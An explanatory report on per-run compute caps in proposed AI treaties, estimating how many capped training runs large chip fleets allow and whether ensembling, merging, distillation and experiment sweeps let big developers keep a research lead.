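# Per-run training caps and the research advantage of large AI chip holdings

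## What a cap on single training runs limits

A per-run cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation that any single AI training run may use. Researchers have proposed such caps since at least 2023, mostly as part of international agreements meant to stop anyone from building an AI system too powerful to control. The most capable models have tended to come from the largest training runs, so limiting the size of a run should also limit the capabilities of the resulting model. But a developer can still make as many runs under the cap as its chips allow, and can use the rest of its computing to test ideas or run the models it already has. One objection to per-run caps is that the companies with the most AI chips would keep their research advantage, because the cap does not restrict much of what they do with those chips.

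### Computation, training and inference

Engineers count the work AI chips do in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. Total FLOP, which measures the size of a whole computation, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of the chips. A legal threshold can use either measure, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements. A per-run cap uses total FLOP.

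The usual unit of chip speed is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, which means it stores each number in 16 binary digits. Real workloads reach only part of that peak, and that share is called utilisation.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 H100s would take two years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which double the chips' peak speed. A thousand H100s under the same conditions would finish in about 12 days. A per-run cap treats the two runs alike because they use the same amount of compute.

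A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is a computation that sets or adjusts them. Developers first pre-train the model to predict text, using an enormous dataset. In post-training, they adjust the same parameters for particular purposes, for example by rewarding answers that turn out to be correct. Alongside both stages, developers run experiments in which they train small models, often many of them, to find out whether a new method works before using it in a final training run. These experiments are also training runs because they change parameters. Inference means running a finished model to produce output, which leaves its parameters unchanged. The output might go to a paying customer or become training data for the next model.

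Models also improve through algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that give the same capability for less computation, or more capability for the same amount. In 2020 a group at OpenAI found that the training computation needed to match AlexNet, the best image-recognition model of 2012, had fallen about 44-fold in seven years, as johnswentworth (2023) recounts in the LessWrong post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*. Scher and colleagues cite more recent work on AI training, which estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by about a factor of three every year.

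### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can build it safely. Under their November 2025 draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that limits AI training everywhere. Article IV sorts training runs by size.

| Size of the run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
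|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |

To get approval in the middle band, a developer must hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP before training starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then agree in writing, and the run may use only methods from an approved list. The coalition's technical body can change the thresholds and make exceptions for uses such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

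A cap of 10^24 FLOP is low by current standards. A run of that size costs around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as much computation. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by then. The draft lets people keep using them, since many are freely downloadable and inspectors could not recall them. The separate limit on post-training exists to stop developers from making large changes to these models.

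MIRI's draft also regulates chips, requiring any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. This helps enforce the cap on training size by limiting the speed of undeclared clusters, which would need years to reach a prohibited total. The rule covers where the chips are and how they are used, but it does not limit how many one owner may keep in a declared facility.

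Two years before MIRI's text, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those from 10^21 FLOP upwards. The treaty would require states to report the location and size of their large hardware stocks, again without limiting them. Miotti and Wasil also expected dangerous systems to need less computation every year as methods improved, so they proposed an annual conference to review the threshold. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), proposed that the United States and the United Kingdom adopt national caps first.

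### Why proposals cap the size of a run

Most people who favour caps would prefer to limit dangerous capabilities directly. But nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do until it exists, and a ban that takes effect only after someone has built the dangerous system may come too late. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why capping total FLOP is the next best option.

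A model's capability roughly tracks the computation used to train it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years. The models have become much more capable over that period. MIRI concedes that the link is loose. A smaller run with better data and methods can produce a more capable model than a larger run, and researchers understand the effects of computation in post-training and inference much less well than in pre-training. No one knows how much computation a dangerous system would take. MIRI describes a cap at 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that this is too little to train one with only the methods that exist when the agreement starts.

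Developers can also estimate the size of a run before it begins, so they are unlikely to cross a FLOP threshold by accident, and a regulator can refuse permission in time. This seems to be why the measure appeals to legislators. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that laws use it mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

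The last advantage is that outsiders can, in principle, check compliance with a cap, because large runs need thousands of expensive chips made by a handful of companies and housed in buildings that draw a great deal of power. In practice, though, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing threshold regime has an independent technical means of verifying the figures that developers report. Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that satellites can reliably detect only facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. External checking is therefore a strong reason to cap very large runs but a weaker reason to set the cap as low as 10^24 FLOP.

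*The Closing Window* (2026) states two conditions for training thresholds to work: advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and the models developers can train below the threshold must stay harmless. The objection about chip holdings concerns the second condition. If a developer can use its remaining chips to find better methods, the models it can train below the threshold will become more capable and may not stay harmless.

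### What the law does in late 2026

No law in force at the end of 2026 appears to ban a training run because of its size. Laws that mention training computation use it to trigger duties. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the main regimes in September. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and places extra obligations on its developer. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP, but the government has since revoked it. The UK uses comparable benchmarks that have no statutory force. None of the three regimes imposes duties on inference.

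The revoked American order used both measures. Besides the reporting rule for models, it required cloud companies to report clusters with fast networking between the machines and a capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s at peak speed. This second rule applied to capacity regardless of what the chips were doing, but it too only required reporting.

A bill now before the US Congress would go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI systems, which its summary defines as those trained on 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new federal department was staffed and had written its rules, after which companies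 would need a charter. The threshold might also change, because the head of the department could redefine "advanced" as the technology develops, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

The bill's permanent ban is based on capabilities. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) describes it as covering superintelligence and any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. So even the most restrictive bill in Congress bans AI by size only temporarily, and Congress has not passed it.

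A law such as the AI Act, which imposes duties on large training runs, lets a developer with enough chips train as large a model as it likes if it meets those duties. Its holdings then give it a direct advantage. The objection is about proposals like MIRI's, which would ban training runs above a cap but leave the developer free to use its chips in other ways.

### The argument from chip holdings

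Before most of the detailed proposals existed, forum writers had noticed that restrictions aimed at large training runs could leave small ones untouched. In a June 2023 LessWrong post, johnswentworth argued that better methods were probably already improving AI faster than larger runs were. johnswentworth added that research on algorithms needs "lots of relatively small runs rather than one relatively big run", and that restrictions on AI chips, as people usually imagined them, would not block small runs. A reader asked about a tax on hardware, which would make small runs more expensive too. Unlike a per-run cap, such a tax acts on the whole stock of chips.

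Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A per-run cap binds each training run separately and does not bind the total computing that a developer uses.
2. The uses of chips that the cap leaves free, chiefly small experiments and inference, produce advances in AI.
3. A developer with more chips gets more of these advances.
4. Nothing else, such as better researchers, better data or the copying of rivals' methods, outweighs that advantage.
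5. Therefore the size of developers' chip holdings decides who leads.

A cap limits every developer's new training runs to the same maximum size, so the leader is whoever gets the most capability out of a permitted run. Better methods can make a large difference. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three per year, a developer one year ahead of its rival gets from 10^24 FLOP what the rival could get only from 3 × 10^24, which the cap forbids. With a two-year lead, the factor is nine. A single discovery can matter as much. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, alone gave a 7.2-fold saving, close to two years of progress at the rate above.

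Developers might at first compete very little over new models, because MIRI's draft leaves the older and larger ones in use. If better methods cut the compute needed for training by a factor of three each year, it would be a little over four years before a run of 10^24 FLOP matched a run of 10^26 FLOP from before the agreement. Until then, a developer would probably gain more by post-training an old model within the 10^23 limit or running it longer on each problem, and more chips help with both.

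Premise 1 depends on how the legal text defines where one run ends and the next begins. MIRI's draft counts any process that optimises an AI's parameters as a training run, but this broad definition does not by itself add separate runs together. MIRI also accepts Premise 2, and its draft restricts research on algorithms for that reason.

Premise 3 is harder to assess because it depends heavily on how quickly the returns from additional chips fall. Ten times the chips might bring ten times the advances, twice as many, or only a few per cent more if developers run out of good ideas to test before they run out of computing. A lead of a few per cent would technically satisfy the premise but have little practical importance.

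Premise 4 is the strongest claim because it compares chips with everything else a developer needs. If it is false and the other premises are true, large chip holdings are still an advantage, but a rival with better researchers or quick access to published methods could overcome it.

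## How many capped runs a large fleet can make

Premise 1 holds that a per-run cap limits each training run but not a developer's total computing. The number of capped runs a developer can make depends on how many chips it has, how fast they work in practice and how much of their time goes to research. It also depends on what counts as one run. Developers can combine the results of several runs in one model, and legal texts differ on when to add those runs together.

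### The fleets of the largest developers

AI companies rarely publish how many chips they have. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates them from power capacity, spending, press reports and its own analysis of data centres. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover all the chips the five developers use for research, training and inference.

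| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, the only one of the five that has disclosed its power capacity year by year. It is much weaker for Google DeepMind and Meta, because Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI labs and other businesses and do not publish the split. DeepMind may well have had more computing power than OpenAI.

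These figures are a year old, and the fleets have grown since. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, which suggests another fourfold increase in computing power, to around seven million H100-equivalents for OpenAI.

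The companies using these chips don't own most of them. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). But it rents many of them out and uses others for products such as recommendation systems. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, or about a million H100-equivalents, which is less than OpenAI alone was using. The Chinese total excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

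Renting can also move capacity quickly from one developer to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceXAI had built for its own models. The number of training runs a developer can make depends on the capacity it can use, whoever owns it.

### Runs per year

The number of full-size runs that a developer can make in a year follows from a single formula:

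runs per year = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds per year × research share ÷ cap

For OpenAI, the calculation uses 1.743 million chips, each with a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, so the research share is one half. The 35% utilisation figure is a fairly cautious assumption.

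At 35% utilisation, a single H100 performs about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Half of OpenAI's fleet performs about 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for about 9,500 runs at a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A laboratory with 10,000 chips that also used half its chips for research, at the same utilisation, could make about 55.

| Cap (FLOP) | Runs per year, OpenAI's fleet | Runs per year, 10,000 chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
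| 10^24 | 9,500 | 55 | 174 |
| 10^25 | 950 | 5.5 | 174 |
| 10^26 | 95 | 0.5 | 174 |

The ratio is the same in every row because each developer's number of runs is its total divided by the same cap. If a regulator lowers the cap a hundredfold, both developers can make a hundred times as many runs, each a hundredth of the size. The ratio changes only if the developers use their chips differently. For example, it would fall to 97 if the smaller laboratory had few customers and could put 90% of its chips into research.

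A per-run cap of 10^24 FLOP would limit OpenAI and the smaller laboratory to the same maximum run size. Without a cap, half of OpenAI's fleet could perform a run of about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, and half of the smaller laboratory's chips could perform one of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The cap would therefore reduce OpenAI's largest run by a factor of more than 2,000 and the smaller laboratory's by a factor of 13. This is a serious restriction on OpenAI, even though it doesn't change the ratio between the two developers' total compute.

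This levelling works less well when the cap is higher. About 370 chips can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in three months at 35% utilisation, but a run of 10^26 would need 37,000. Under the higher cap, the laboratory with 10,000 chips and OpenAI could legally make runs of the same maximum size, but the laboratory would need almost two years to complete one on half its fleet, while OpenAI could do it in four days.

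All these figures are rough. The 90% range for OpenAI's fleet gives 6,800 to 11,900 runs at 10^24. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to count training computation under the EU's AI Act, assume 50% utilisation in their worked examples. Using that rate would raise the central figure to 13,600. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) bases its H100-equivalents on chips' peak speed with 8-bit numbers, so converting them to 16-bit speed is approximate. The calculation also treats the fleet as constant, although OpenAI's quadrupled during 2025.

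The figure of 9,500 runs expresses the total computing that the cap does not limit. It is not a forecast of what OpenAI would do, because developers spend much of their research computing on experiments, many of them far smaller than the cap.

The same formula gives longer times for small clusters than MIRI's draft agreement does. In the draft, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP and 7.3 days to perform 10^22. Their assumptions give the same speed as running the chips continuously at their full 16-bit peak. At 35% of that peak, the times would be 5.7 years and three weeks. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions optimistic, which is the right direction to err for a safety margin.

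### What many capped runs add up to

If a developer keeps the results of 9,500 runs separate, none of its models can be better than the best model that one capped run can produce. But developers have ways of combining runs, and if these worked well enough, the cap would limit the capability of each part of a system but not of the whole system.

One old method is the ensemble, which averages the predictions of several independently trained models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested ensembles on a small dataset of 200 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A single model with 300 million parameters reached a loss of 3.57, where loss is the average error in predicting the next token and lower is better. Larger single models did better, but the trend suggested that even an infinitely large one would not get below 3.43. For ensembles of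 the 300-million-parameter models, the trend pointed to a loss of 3.34 as more models were added, and three models were enough to get below 3.43.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found a similar benefit when they trained models repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Four models together had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, for the same training computation.

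But the benefit of adding models runs out quickly. In the mathematical model that Yang and colleagues analyse, the loss of an ensemble of E models is

loss = shared error + (individual error ÷ E)

Averaging cannot remove the shared error, which comes from what all the models have in common, such as their training data. The individual error comes from random differences between the models, and averaging divides it by the number of models. Averaging two models removes half of this error, and averaging eight removes seven-eighths. Kim and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in their experiments.

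The smaller laboratory's 55 runs would already remove 98% of it. On the loss figures above, going from 55 models to 9,500 would lower the loss by only about another 0.004, so a developer that uses its runs this way gains almost nothing from having 174 times as many. Kim and colleagues estimated that they could lower the loss to 3.17 by making the individual models larger as well as more numerous, but a per-run cap restricts how large each model can be.

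A larger fleet might do somewhat better if it also trained each model for longer, up to the cap. In the theory of Yang and colleagues, which holds the data and the size of each model fixed, the removable part of the loss is then inversely proportional to total computation in the best case and to its fourth root in the worst. With 174 times the computation, a developer would reduce that part by a factor of between 3.6 and 174, but the shared error would remain.

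It is also unclear how far these results apply to capped runs. Both experiments had plentiful computing but scarce data, and a per-run cap makes computing the scarce resource. At the standard ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, which Kim and colleagues mention, a run of 10^24 FLOP would train a model of about 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. Text is not scarce at that scale, since one of the models in the European Commission's examples trained on 36 trillion tokens. The experiments were also far smaller, with each of the 300-million-parameter models taking roughly 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the cap.

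An ensemble also takes more compute to use, because every model in it has to process every request. Merging avoids this by averaging the models' parameters to produce a single model of the original size. The models must have the same architecture, so developers usually start with one base model and train copies of it for different purposes. According to *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), the gains from merging fall roughly as 1/k, where k is the number of models, and most of them come from the first few models. The loss also approaches a floor that depends on the size of the base model. A per-run cap limits how good that base model can be, and merging more models does not lower the floor.

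Distillation is a more flexible way to combine several models into one. A developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of one or more "teachers". Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into one student the size of a single member, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) compares methods for combining fine-tuned models and reports that a distilled model was slightly more accurate than a plain average of the parameters. Preparing the ensemble and then distilling it took about twice as much optimisation as merging directly.

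Developers now use distillation to combine specialist models. They train separate copies of a base model for tasks such as mathematics or programming, then train one student model on the outputs of all the copies. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report for a language model of that name, describes doing this with seven specialists. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) and *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describe similar methods.

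The best recent result comes from *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), in which a student model learned from four specialists, all copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model. The student's average score was 58.77, 14.12 points above the specialists' average and 11.09 points above that of a model trained on all four tasks at once. It also beat each specialist at its own task. However, the student was also earning rewards for its own correct answers while it learned from the specialists, so not all of the improvement came from combining them. When a student only imitated the specialists, its score rose quickly to their average and then stopped rising.

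Plain distillation of specialists thus seems to broaden a model more reliably than it improves performance on any one task. Breadth is still valuable under a cap. A developer that trains seven specialists in separate runs can use up to seven times the per-run limit, and the student may acquire most of what they learned. The number of useful specialists is modest, though, and a laboratory with 55 runs a year could train quite a few of them.

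Repeatedly training a finished model on new data comes closest to a single large run. Each run starts from the parameters that the last one produced, so the computation accumulates in one model. Kim and colleagues report results for one such step with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, which initially averaged 24.25 on three mathematics tests. Further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text raised the average to 30.59, and training on the full set of 73 billion tokens raised it to 39.23. With better settings and several passes over the data, training on the 4 billion tokens raised it to 35.82, and an ensemble of eight such models reached 40.58.

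Even the version with 73 billion tokens took only about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, far below any of the limits in MIRI's draft. The test covered only mathematics, and a small model has more room to improve than a large one. But there is no reason in principle why the gains from several such steps should stop adding up after the second or third. If a developer pauses a run, saves the parameters and resumes a week later, the computation is the same as if it had never stopped. Whether the law treats this as one run or two depends on how it defines a run.

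### What counts as one run

Scher and colleagues' broad definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters." Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training, such as how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of data. In a search, the developer trains many models with different settings and keeps the settings that work best.

The natural reading is that the whole search counts as one run. Suppose a developer trains 400 trial models with 5 × 10^21 FLOP each. None of them alone would need approval under the draft, but together they use 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the cap. The definition therefore adds up the compute of separately trained models in this one case. It doesn't specify how big a search must be to count as "large-scale", or whether the models in an ensemble or a family of specialists also form a single run.

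The draft sets a stricter limit on further training of an existing model, 10^23 FLOP per post-training run, but it has no explicit rule for a series of such runs. If a developer did ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each on the same model, the total would be 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and inspectors would have to decide whether this was ten permitted runs or one prohibited run. They would know about the runs, however, because every run of that size needs their written approval in advance.

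Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer should generally count all the computation that contributed to the finished model's capabilities. It must include the training of any existing model it started from and of every model it merged. It must also count the inference used to generate private training data, including data it discarded. For example, if it generated 100 samples and trained on the best ten, it must count the inference for all 100.

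Developers may leave out several other things:

- the training of teacher models used in distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
- evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model
- exploratory research and failed experiments, if they help only through what the researchers learn from them

The guidelines exclude teachers, but *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), written a few months before they came out, recommends counting all the computation in a project, including teachers. It makes exceptions for existing open resources, such as models anyone can download, and for work done only to reduce risks to society. It cites an earlier European Commission document in support of counting teachers, so the Commission appears to have changed its position.

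Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, then makes eight copies and trains each as a specialist with 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 7.2 × 10^23 for all eight. It can merge the specialists by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation. Or it can distil them into the original base model, which takes another 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train the student and process the text it learns from.

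The table below shows how a cap of 10^24 FLOP would apply to the two resulting models. It uses the EU's method of counting compute but not the EU's threshold, which is higher and only triggers duties.

| What the rule counts | Merged model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Each run separately, with MIRI's limits | Allowed: no run exceeds its limit | Allowed: no run exceeds its limit |
| Computation behind the finished model, as in the EU guidelines | 1.22 × 10^24: over the cap | 5.9 × 10^23: under the cap |
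| The whole project | 1.22 × 10^24: over the cap | 1.31 × 10^24: over the cap |

The base model and the specialists are the same in both columns. Under the EU's method, the developer counts the specialists' training computation if it averages their parameters, but not if it uses them as teachers, even though distillation takes more computation overall. That may be reasonable for a law that imposes duties on the providers of finished models. Under a hard cap, whether a model complied would depend on a technical choice that has little to do with the model's capability.

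Oddly, the whole-project rule would give a lower total if the developer had downloaded an open base model instead of training one. *Practical Principles* would leave out the base model's 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and both models would fall below the cap. The European Commission would still count that computation. But if a second company does the further training, the Commission treats it as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

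Other accounting details can also decide a close case. The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could in good faith report the merged model at 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the cap. That tolerance suits a reporting threshold but would be generous for a ban. The European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, and Scher and colleagues also count an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP. Since an H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, a developer that trains in 8-bit could reach the cap in about half the time and fit up to twice as many full-size runs into a year.

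Stricter counting would leave a developer fewer ways to build one model out of many runs, but the developer could still train just as many separate models. Even if each project, including any teacher models, had to stay within 10^24 FLOP, OpenAI's research computing would be enough for about 9,500 projects a year, and the smaller laboratory's for about 55. Premise 1 therefore holds under all three rules, unless a regulator interprets "project" to cover everything a developer does, which would make the rule a cap on total research computing.

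The exclusion of exploratory research may be the most important item in the EU guidelines for the objection about chip holdings. A developer can use any amount of computing to find a better training method, and none of it counts towards the next model's total if the developer carries over only what its researchers learned.

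## What large experiment sweeps buy

Under a per-run cap, a large developer could put nearly all of its research compute into experiments. If it released ten models a year, each trained with the full 10^24 FLOP, those ten runs would take about 0.1% of the research compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, or 18% of what a laboratory with 10,000 chips has. Premise 2 is that the uses of chips that the cap does not restrict produce advances in AI. Experiments have done so in the past, but training runs were also growing quickly then, and the same research might not produce as much progress if run sizes stopped growing.

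### What developers test before a final run

The simplest kind of experiment is an ablation, in which a developer removes or replaces one part of a model, leaves everything else unchanged, and trains it again to measure how much that part contributed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of ablations on a language model with 3.6 million parameters. When the model's method of tracking word order was replaced with an older one, it needed 44% more computation to reach the same loss.

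Developers also run hyperparameter searches, often called sweeps, and data-mixture tests, which look for the best proportions of web pages, code, scientific papers and other sources in the training data. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes how developers can train small models on many mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the proportions, and search for the mixture with the best predicted performance. One such method, RegMix, relies on the assumption that mixtures rank in much the same order for small and large models.

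In a scaling ladder, the developer trains one design at several sizes and fits a curve through the results. The usual curve is

loss = floor + (A ÷ parameters^a) + (B ÷ data^b)

The floor is the error that no amount of training removes. The developer estimates the floor and the curve's other constants from its runs, and can then extend the curve to the size of the final run. This is useful because the design with the lower loss in small runs can have the higher loss in large ones if the two designs' curves differ in steepness.

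### What developers spend on experiments

Final training runs are a small part of what developers spend on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share for three companies. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

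| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs themselves. For most models, they converted an estimate of the training FLOP into money:

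cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimate assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. Drawing values from these ranges 50,000 times showed how much the answer varied. Since companies pay for research some months before a model comes out, the estimate compares each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

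The OpenAI total is less certain than the other two. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The documents gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, whose cost was spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024.

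MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12%. That figure is probably too low, because the research spending on Hailuo is still counted in the total.

The rest of the money paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and training models that the companies never released. The study measures spending, not FLOP. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments, while researchers fix bugs or restart failed jobs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final run. Even if OpenAI's other research got only half as many FLOP per dollar as its final runs, final runs would still account for only about 18% of the FLOP.

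These companies presumably would not spend so much on preparation if they learned nothing from it, which is some support for Premise 2, but their spending doesn't show how much they learned per dollar. Denain and Wu also point out that a competitor who finds out what worked could skip much of the exploration. For this reason, they expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle it.

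### Testing ideas at the permitted size

Without a cap, a leading developer's final run is much larger than most of its test runs. It therefore has to test ideas on small models, and those that work there often fail on a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Good ideas can also look useless in small tests. Epoch AI suggests that training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time.

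A cap removes this problem for a developer with enough chips. If no final run may exceed 10^24 FLOP, a test of that size directly shows how a new method performs at the scale of a final run. A developer with enough chips for thousands of these tests can try every promising idea at full size, while a laboratory limited to 55 runs a year must still screen most of its ideas on small models. The cap thus lets owners of many chips be more certain about which methods work at full scale than they can be today, at least for pre-training.

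The value of that certainty depends on how badly small tests mislead. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) explains one way they can. Suppose a developer has a billion tokens of excellent text and wants to know what share of the training data it should be. If it makes up 10% of a test on 10 billion tokens, the model reads it once. At the same share of a final run on a trillion tokens, the model reads it 100 times, and by then has little left to learn from it. The best mixture in the small test is therefore systematically wrong for the final run.

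Smaller developers seem to suffer more from such errors. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), many language-model teams test data mixtures on mid-sized models, which gives accurate results but costs more than many research institutes can afford. Very small models are cheaper, but they tend to give inaccurate results for harder skills such as mathematics and programming. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks, models score no better than chance until their training runs are large, so developers cannot use small tests to tell a good method from a bad one.

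However, some of these failures come from badly designed tests, which a small laboratory can fix. In *Repetition Mismatch*, small experiments predicted the right mixture once their number of repetitions matched that of the planned final run. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) also reports formulas that predicted the results of larger runs from small ones, though the small runs together used about as much compute as the large ones.

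The most encouraging evidence for small laboratories comes from *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 hyperparameter settings at each size, the results followed no visible curve. With 64 settings a rough curve appeared, and with 256 it became accurate. Small models had seemed unreliable largely because researchers had not tuned them well enough. Small laboratories can tune them properly, since a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single chip.

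Lourie and colleagues also found that larger models are easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best possible loss, and at 134 million, 28.1% did. A developer would need about 37 random tries at the smaller size, and 10 at the larger, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these settings. If this trend continues up to the size of a capped run, nobody will need thousands of full-size runs to find good hyperparameters.

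A run of 10^24 FLOP could train a 90-billion-parameter model, which would be more than 300 times the size of the largest model Lourie and colleagues tested. They warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate a curve, and that research on data probably needs different techniques. Full-size tests would therefore still be useful, especially for questions about data, but a careful laboratory could answer many questions about model design without them.

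### How quickly the returns fall

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows why 174 times as many runs may bring far less than 174 times the benefit. Suppose each full-size run tests one new idea, the quality of the ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), each idea is independent of the others, and the developer keeps the best one.

| Full-size runs | Expected quality of the best idea, in standard deviations above the mean |
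|---|---|
| 55 | 2.3 |
| 550 | 3.1 |
| 5,500 | 3.7 |
| 9,500 | 3.8 |

OpenAI's 9,500 runs give about 1.7 times the gain of the smaller laboratory's 55. If one standard deviation were worth a 10% improvement in training efficiency, the smaller laboratory's best idea would improve efficiency by about 24% and OpenAI's by about 44%.

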